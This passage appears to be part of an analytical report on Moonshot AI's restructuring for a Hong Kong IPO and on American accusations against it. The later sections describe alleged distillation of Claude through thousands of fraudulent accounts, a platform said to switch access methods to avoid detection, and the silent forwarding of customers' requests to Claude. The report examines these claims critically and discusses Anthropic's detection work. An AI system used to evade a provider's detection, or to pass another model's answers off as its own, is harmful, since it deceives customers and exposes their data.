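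Bloomberg Law's *Moonshot AI to Overhaul Structure to Win Nod for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) describes Moonshot as having a red-chip structure, while The Next Web's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing* describes a VIE with a Cayman parent. These descriptions are compatible because a group can have an overseas parent and control its Chinese business by contract.

The overseas parent may also explain why Yang still holds 51.8% of the domestic entity after many funding rounds. If most investors still held their shares through the Cayman company, they would not have appeared on the Chinese register, and Yang's percentage will fall as they move their holdings to the domestic entity.

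### Why Beijing's rules changed the plan

As late as January 2026, a Chinese AI company could list in Hong Kong with this kind of structure. Caixin Global's *China’s Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms’ IPO Paths* (2026) reports that MiniMax did so through a Cayman company with a VIE. Chinese regulators became stricter after a rush of Hong Kong listings. The securities regulator often required companies to explain why they needed a VIE, CnTechPost reports.

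The Standard's *Moonshot AI plans to restructure corporate framework for HK IPO* reports that regulators had restricted applications from red-chip companies to avoid capital outflows. When a Cayman company sells shares, it receives the proceeds outside China and can leave them there. A mainland company is easier for regulators to supervise, and Chinese law applies directly to its shareholders.

Control of the technology was another concern. In April the Chinese government blocked the American company Meta from buying Manus, an AI agent developer with Chinese founders, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. It did so even though, as Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) explains, Manus had dissolved its original Chinese company, moved its core team to Singapore and set up a new overseas holding structure before agreeing to the sale for about $2 billion. Withers' *First public blocking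 of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) discusses the order alongside the tighter treatment of red-chip listings and considers whether 2026 was a turning point for foreign investors.

The Manus order concerned a takeover, so it didn't legally oblige Moonshot to do anything, but it probably made an exemption seem less likely. Regulators were willing to undo the sale of a company that had already left China, so they were unlikely to let a Beijing developer of one of the country's best models keep its parent company in the Cayman Islands.

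StepFun, a rival developer chaired by Yin Qi, had decided by mid-April to drop its offshore structure, but three sources said Moonshot was still undecided, according to Invezz's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to drop offshore structure for IPO* (2026). Caixin Global describes the choice as a dilemma for Moonshot because Tencent had invested offshore. Moonshot first asked for an exemption, then e-mailed shareholders in the week of 18 May to say that it would start dismantling its offshore structure.

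### Moving the investors into a Chinese company

To unwind a structure like this, a company normally makes its Chinese business the parent of the whole group and cancels the contracts used to control it. Investors exchange their Cayman shares for shares in the Chinese company, keeping the same percentage stakes. The Chinese company also has to become a joint-stock company, because only that form can issue shares for trading on an exchange. Finally, the group closes the Cayman company or leaves it dormant.

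The exchange of shares is usually the difficult part. Every investor has to agree, including those whose special rights have no exact equivalent in Chinese law, and the exchange can be taxed even though nobody has sold anything for cash. Moonshot also had to carry out the exchange while adding new investors in July and again between August and October.

Dina reported on 22 July that Moonshot would finish the restructuring by the end of the month. The Chinese company became a joint-stock company on 29 July, according to registration records cited by KrASIA, but KrASIA could not confirm from those records that the other changes were complete. Sacra cites a Wall Street Journal report of 13 November that Moonshot was still transferring investors' stakes to its main Chinese company and deactivating the Cayman one. The work had taken about six months by then.

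Foreign funds can't always hold shares in a Chinese company as freely as they held the Cayman shares. Moonshot said they could stay invested through a planned joint venture, according to KrASIA's *Moonshot AI plans IPO revamp*. The venture would probably be a company registered in China with both Chinese and foreign shareholders, though Moonshot has not published the details. If the usual limits on foreign ownership apply, Moonshot may also need to keep some licensed internet services separate from the foreign-owned part of the business.

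The joint venture lets dollar investors keep a stake, but it doesn't guarantee them an easy sale. When a mainland company lists in Hong Kong, its existing shares need a further regulatory step before anyone can trade them there. At Zhipu, 46% of shares were still unlisted almost eleven months after the IPO. This could be a serious problem for a foreign fund that has promised to return money to its investors by a set year.

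Dina notes that the change allows Moonshot to raise money inside China. State funds and other investors with yuan can buy shares in a Chinese company directly, without first getting permission to send money abroad. If the national AI fund did help lead the July round, the coming restructuring may well have made its investment simpler.

### From the first talks to the filing

China Daily (2026) reported that Moonshot was considering a Hong Kong listing by late March, when Zhipu and MiniMax were each worth about $40 billion. Yang had argued in December that private investors would supply more money than a listing would. That was still true in July, when Moonshot raised $3.5 billion privately, more than the $3 billion it reportedly hoped to raise by listing.

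Unlike a private round, a listing gives existing investors a way to sell and lets employees eventually turn their shares into cash. It also lets the company raise more money quickly, as Zhipu did with its $4 billion share sale in July.

In July Moonshot asked its shareholders to approve a resolution on the listing and told them the company could list within six months. *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* reports that the company had been preparing this step before it released K3, so the model's success didn't prompt the decision to list, though it may have improved the price Moonshot could expect.

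Early in August IFR, a financial news service owned by Reuters, reported that Moonshot might apply for a Hong Kong listing that month. A denial followed, which TechNode's *Insider says report of Moonshot AI filing for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) attributes to a person familiar with the matter and KrASIA attributes to Moonshot itself. KrASIA reported, based on its own information, that the company would apply by 30 September.

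Moonshot applied well before that. Osawa's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* notes that the Chinese outlet LatePost reported the confidential filing on Wednesday 2 September. TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026) puts the filing in the same week, so IFR's August date was wrong by only a few days. IFR reported the filing that Thursday, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI to go public in Hong Kong as early as Q4*.

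The application form is called an A1. A company that files it confidentially can answer the exchange's questions without showing its accounts to competitors, and can withdraw without much embarrassment if the review goes badly. The company has to publish its prospectus before it sells any shares, so investors will eventually see audited figures for Moonshot's revenue and losses.

Goldman Sachs and China International Capital Corporation (CICC) had been working with Moonshot since early in the year. China Money Network adds Deutsche Bank. *Moonshot AI Reportedly Planning Hong Kong IPO*, on the website Daily News, also names Bank of America as overall coordinator, but it lists no references, and the better-sourced reports don't mention that bank.

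The listing needs approval from the mainland securities regulator as well as the exchange, because Chinese regulators treat a Hong Kong listing as an overseas one. Gordon warns that companies working on strategic technologies may have difficulty getting the mainland regulator's approval.

### $3 billion or $5 billion

IFR reported a target of about $3 billion in both August and September. Kitson wrote in October that Moonshot might hope for as much as $5 billion. The higher figure may not be an increase, because Daily News, a weak source on its own, had already given a range of $3 billion to $5 billion in early September.

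If Moonshot is worth $50 billion just before the listing, raising $3 billion would mean selling 5.7% of the company, and raising $5 billion would mean selling 9.1%. A small float could cause the same problem for Moonshot as it did for Zhipu, particularly if Moonshot raises only $3 billion, because existing shareholders would mostly be unable to sell for the first year.

Either amount would be large for Hong Kong. When Gordon wrote in July, the city's biggest IPO of 2026 was that of Luxshare, an Apple supplier, which had raised $3.1 billion. Zhongji Innolight, which makes equipment for AI data centres, was about to pass it with a planned $8 billion. Investors had evidently been willing to buy on that scale, but Moonshot has far less revenue than either company.

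### A second listing in Shanghai

In September Moonshot was also exploring a listing in Shanghai, according to a South China Morning Post report that Ruberry summarises. Ruberry cites the need for cash and worries about the long queue for Hong Kong listings.

Hong Kong attracts international investors, while Shanghai gives a company access to mainland savers, who have been enthusiastic about AI shares. Gordon finds that companies with "national champion" status tend to list on the mainland first, while large internet companies tend to list in Hong Kong. DeepSeek is following that pattern and aims to list on Shanghai's STAR market, a board for technology companies, as early as the second quarter of 2027. Moonshot arguably belongs to both groups. It has foreign venture investors and makes most of its sales overseas, but it also has state shareholders and a model that officials are proud of.

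The restructuring made the idea more practical, because a Chinese joint-stock company can issue one class of shares in Shanghai and another in Hong Kong. Moonshot dismantled its Cayman structure to satisfy regulators, and doing so also gave it a choice of markets that it hadn't had in the spring.

Listing in both Hong Kong and Shanghai would also mean a second review and another set of disclosure rules. If Moonshot was mainly worried about the Hong Kong queue, adding Shanghai would make little sense unless it planned to list there later. Kitson's October report and Sacra's November profile mention only Hong Kong, so Shanghai seems to have remained an option rather than a firm plan.

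### The move to early 2027

| When reported | Application | Expected listing | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Not given | Possibly within six months | Not given |
| Early August | As early as August (denied) | Not given | About $3 billion |
| Later in August | By 30 September | End of 2026 or first quarter of 2027 | Not given |
| 3 September | Filed | Fourth quarter of 2026 or first quarter of 2027 | About $3 billion |
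| 7 October | Filed | First quarter of 2027 | Up to $5 billion |

The expected listing date has moved less than it might seem. Six months from the July resolution would be January 2027, and reports in August and September already included the first quarter of 2027 as a possibility. By October, the reports no longer included a 2026 listing.

Kitson blames the uncertainty on the Chinese data-security investigations. The late close of the $50 billion round may by itself have ruled out a 2026 listing. Hong Kong's exchange generally wants pre-IPO investors to complete their purchases at least 28 days before a company first applies to list or, failing that, at least 120 days before trading begins. Moonshot applied while its round was still open, so it would need to wait the 120 days. If the round had closed on 27 August as planned, trading could have started in the last week of December. A close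 in early October moves the earliest start to about the beginning of February.

The unfinished restructuring is another possible reason, since Moonshot can hardly sell shares in its Chinese company before settling who already owns it. The arbitration over Recurrent AI also raises a question about ownership, and Moonshot would have to disclose the dispute in its prospectus if it were still unresolved.

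Some institutions in the pre-IPO round had thought the first quarter a fairly good time to list, according to KrASIA. But many early investors in Zhipu, Moonshot's closest rival, can sell their shares from 8 January, when Zhipu's first year of trading ends. A December listing would have come before then. In February, Moonshot's banks may be asking investors for billions of dollars just as those shareholders are selling.

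Kitson reported that Moonshot could begin informal discussions with possible IPO investors in October. Banks use such meetings to gauge what price investors will accept before setting a price range. As of Sacra's late-November update, Moonshot, valued at $50 billion, had neither listed nor given a date for its listing.

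## The American accusations and the Chinese data investigation

Between February and September 2026, Anthropic, the White House and three American security agencies accused Moonshot of copying American AI models on a large scale. The White House also alleged that Moonshot had obtained banned Nvidia chips. In September, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had sent its own customers' requests to Claude, and China's internet regulator began to investigate. Anthropic gave the most detail, but outsiders can't check its records, and the government's claims go further than anything Anthropic has published. Investors still kept paying Moonshot's asking price. Their most serious risk is probably a Chinese order suspending Kimi or delaying the listing, because a fine would be small.

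### Anthropic's claim in February

Many developers distil their own models, as Moonshot did with K3's specialist versions. Anthropic objects to competitors secretly training their models on Claude's answers. It doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese developer that wants Claude's answers in bulk has to go through intermediaries.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and 3.4 million to Moonshot. Moonshot's requests focused on coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents that use tools or operate a computer, which is close to what Moonshot sells. Anthropic said it identified Moonshot by matching request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

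A match with particular people would be strong evidence, but Anthropic published neither the accounts nor the requests. It also competes with Moonshot for developers, and it used the same post to argue for export controls on chips. The count could still be correct, but it doesn't show how much Claude's answers improved any Kimi model.

### The White House accusation in July

On 22 July, six days after K3's release, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, made two accusations in a post on X. The first was that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand" (Stan, *White House*, 2026). The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell line, and the United States forbids its sale to Chinese firms. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that a memo in May had reaffirmed the ban, and that officials were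 examining whether companies had used a loophole to ship advanced chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad. Nvidia and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

Kratsios wrote that the purpose was "likely" to train AI models, so the headlines about banned chips in K3 are more definite than his post. Buying the servers and using chips in Thailand may also differ legally, because American export rules have traditionally covered shipping chips more clearly than renting time on them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes both smuggling and remote access as ways Chinese developers make up for a shortage of computing power. That makes the accusation plausible, but it isn't evidence about Moonshot in particular.

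The second accusation was that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to build K3, using a "sophisticated internal platform" that switched between access methods to avoid detection. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) noted that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3.

Moonshot had already denied a similar claim. On 21 July Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, told reporters that K3's improvement came from its original architecture and that it was not a distilled copy of an existing model, as 李 reported for National Business Daily. His denial leaves open whether Moonshot used some of Claude's answers in training. But 李 also cites a significant concession from Dean Ball of OpenAI, a competitor. Ball attacked K3 for undermining the profits of frontier developers but accepted that distillation could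 not account for its performance.

Moonshot did not answer Bloomberg's questions about Kratsios's post, but one of its employees, Randy Xian, replied on X. He joked that the company must have trained K3 in 15 days, since Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

The joke is a weaker defence than it looks. Fable 5 already ranked above Zhipu's new model for web development in June, and Anthropic then temporarily shut Fable 5 down, so 1 July was probably the date of its return. A developer can also add another model's answers late in training, which takes much less time than the earlier stages. The dates make it very unlikely that Fable 5 shaped most of K3's training, but they don't rule out the use of older Claude models, which Moonshot could have used for months.

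Other AI experts called the accusations "political" and "reckless", and pointed out that a model's output has no copyright. The copyright point is a good answer to Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, who had called the alleged distillation a "heist" of intellectual property, but it doesn't address the complaint about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service. Chinese officials rejected the accusation within two days and said the country's AI sector had made its progress independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

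### The security agencies' advisory

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused Moonshot and five other developers of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They made the accusation in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. They think the Chinese government probably knew, and they describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

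The advisory's summary names the DeepSeek models that allegedly benefited but gives no such detail for Moonshot. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports a more specific allegation from the advisory, that Moonshot had extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5 for training. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin that American companies had lobbied rather than sued because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

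Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, replied the next day. According to the Russian state news agency Sputnik, she said China's AI came from self-reliance and open cooperation, and asked the United States to stop making false accusations and smearing China. She also called for the two countries to work together on AI. Her reply was about distillation in general, a day before Anthropic made its allegation about customers' data.

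### Anthropic's report of 10 September

Anthropic made its second set of claims in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a 154-page report. The report attributes more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, nearly seven times the figure in the February post.

The report gives little support to the government's claim that Fable 5 went into K3. Anthropic wrote that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or the related Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is by Zhipu. For Moonshot, the report mentions Opus, an older and cheaper line. The agencies may have had evidence from elsewhere, such as the cloud companies that also sell Claude. But Anthropic is the alleged victim and had been tracking Moonshot for months, so the claim remains poorly supported.

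Anthropic also made a new allegation that Moonshot had silently forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and shown the customers Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. It counted almost 300,000 forwarded requests in one ten-day period, sent through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It said that Moonshot had saved at least some of these exchanges and used them to extract Claude's reasoning for training.

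That comes to about 30,000 requests a day. Kimi had roughly 9 million monthly users at the end of 2025, so Moonshot would have forwarded one request a day for every 300 of them. If the count is right, most customers were still getting answers from Kimi. Customers who doubt K3's quality can run the published weights on other machines, where Moonshot cannot forward their requests.

The content of the requests was more damaging than their number. Anthropic judged that one user was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. This user had loaded surveillance data on one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities. Another user, an engineer building a system for a large state-owned company, had revealed internal code and working login details from several major Chinese companies.

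Sputnik and the Israeli news site ynet reported that users had not known about the forwarding. Anthropic was less certain, writing that customers thought they were using Kimi but that it didn't know whether Moonshot had notified them.

OpenAI made a similar complaint at the end of the month, saying it had interrupted a distillation campaign against its models and linked the campaign to Moonshot (Erard, 2026, *OpenAI dispara contra los creadores de Kimi por supuestamente copiar su IA*). Evidence from a second company would make the general accusation more credible, though OpenAI is also a competitor.

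### The Cyberspace Administration's investigation

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) licenses AI services and controls what data companies may send abroad. On 22 September, The Information reported in *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the CAC was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot. Stan (2026) writes in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that the CAC had summoned all seven developers Anthropic named, but soon concentrated on these two because of the examples in Anthropic's report.

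The CAC evidently cared more about what the companies might have sent out of China than about how much they had taken from Claude. Alibaba was not its focus, although Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to the company. Anthropic's examples for Moonshot and DeepSeek included Chinese surveillance, police and corporate data, but its account of Alibaba's campaign did not.

CAC officials visited both companies' offices and interviewed executives and staff to judge how serious the leak was, according to Sputnik's summary of Western reports. Ynet reports that the authorities are examining how the information reached Claude and whether the companies broke China's data transfer rules. Beijing's concern is understandable, since Anthropic had to be able to read the camera footage and login details to describe them.

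If Moonshot admits to the CAC that it forwarded requests, it confirms an important part of Anthropic's account. If it denies this, investigators can check the denial against its server records. No outsider has been able to check those records, so a published finding from the CAC would be better evidence than anything the American accusers have released.

As of 22 September, the CAC had not decided on any penalty, and neither company had commented publicly. Stan had not independently verified The Information's report. The investigation still seemed to be open on 7 October, when Kitson reported on the planned listing.

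### American limits on chips and on investment

*Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the United States restricted China's access to chips but not to capital, so Western banks are free to help Moonshot raise billions. These banks include Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and, according to a Bloomberg report that Constantin cites, Bank of America.

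Since January 2025, a US Treasury rule has restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies. Americans may not buy a stake in a private Chinese company that develops an AI system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Above 10²³ operations, they have to notify the Treasury.

By the earlier estimate, training K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is in the range that requires only notification. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so at six operations per parameter it would pass 10²⁵ after about 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than the 15.5 trillion Moonshot used to train K2. In July Huang said that a new training method using 20 trillion tokens matched the results others got from 40 trillion. If K3 was trained on 20 trillion, it took about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, not counting reinforcement learning. The rules therefore probably barred American funds from joining the $50 billion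 round.

Constantin is closer to the truth about the listing, because the Treasury rule makes an exception for publicly traded shares. An American fund could buy Moonshot's shares on the Hong Kong exchange, though how the exception applies to shares sold in the IPO, before trading starts, is less clear. The listing would thus let Moonshot's existing investors sell to buyers who were mostly shut out of its last private round.

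The exception may not last. In December 2025 Congress passed a law that expands the Treasury's rule and gave the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write the new regulations. Moonshot hopes to list around then. The Treasury keeps a separate list of Chinese companies with alleged military links, and Americans may not buy even the publicly traded shares of those companies.

Tighter limits on American investment would probably have made little difference to Moonshot in 2026. The investors named in its rounds were mostly Chinese companies, Chinese venture firms and state funds, and they offered more than it had asked for. Computing power was much scarcer than money. Moonshot had raised billions of dollars since December, but in July it stopped selling new subscriptions because it had too few chips. The chip controls were the tighter constraint, even if Moonshot found ways around them.

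### What the accusations could cost investors

Investors seem to have taken the American accusations calmly. The $3.5 billion round closed a week after Kratsios's post, at the price set in June. Moonshot was already seeking a $50 billion valuation when he wrote it, and still was in September. The accusations may have helped keep that figure from rising as sales tripled, but the fall in Zhipu's and MiniMax's shares may have too.

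The table gives rough costs for five possible outcomes. For chips, cloud sales and a suspension, the cost is the lost yearly revenue multiplied by 50, the ratio of Moonshot's $50 billion valuation to its August ARR.

| Outcome | Assumption | Effect on the valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 1,000 chips | 19,000 chips serve $1 billion of sales a year | $2.6 billion |
| No deal with American cloud companies | They would have sold $500 million a year and paid Moonshot 30% | $7.5 billion |
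| Fine of 5% of yearly revenue | 2026 revenue of $700 million | $35 million |
| Permanent suspension in China | Half of sales come from China | $25 billion |
| Listing six months late | Investors want a return of 20% a year | $4.4 billion |

The chip figure would be higher for GB300s, which are faster than the chips the estimate assumes. If Moonshot used them mainly for training, losing them would delay its next model instead of cutting current sales. A delay could be worse than lost sales for a company that depends on frequent releases.

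The American cloud companies were still willing to talk to Moonshot about sharing revenue a month after Kratsios's post. But the government could forbid such a contract, and the September advisory gave the companies more reason to be cautious. Without a deal, Moonshot would lose expected income rather than existing sales, so the effect depends on how much of that income investors had counted on.

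Washington could also put Moonshot on the Entity List, which would require suppliers to get a licence before sending it American technology. It added Zhipu to the list in January 2025, and Zhipu's market value still reached $128 billion in June 2026. But Zhipu sold mainly to customers in China at the time, while Moonshot earns most of its revenue abroad, so being on the list could hurt Moonshot more by scaring off foreign customers.

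China's personal information law sets a maximum fine of 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's revenue. Moonshot's 2025 revenue was so low that the fixed amount would be larger until 2027, when the percentage would apply to 2026 revenue. Other data laws could add penalties, but these would also be small compared with the money Moonshot has raised.

A suspension would be far more expensive. In 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York, the CAC ordered app stores to remove its apps, and Didi could not register new users until January 2023. The CAC also fined it about $1.2 billion. Moonshot sells more abroad than Didi did and has state funds among its shareholders, so Beijing has good reasons to treat it more gently. The $25 billion in the table is therefore an extreme case. It assumes that domestic sales never return and that China supplies half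 of revenue, which is probably too much, since overseas sales overtook domestic ones in February.

The most likely harm to investors is a delayed listing. Chinese rules forbid overseas listings that the authorities consider a danger to national security, and the securities regulator would be unlikely to approve Moonshot's listing while the CAC was still deciding whether military data had leaked. The $4.4 billion figure covers only the delay. Investors could lose more if AI shares fell in the meantime, or if the Treasury's new regulations kept American buyers out.

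Moonshot will also have to describe any unresolved investigation in its prospectus. Its directors are legally responsible for the contents, so it would be harder for the company to answer the questions about Claude with only an employee's joke on X.
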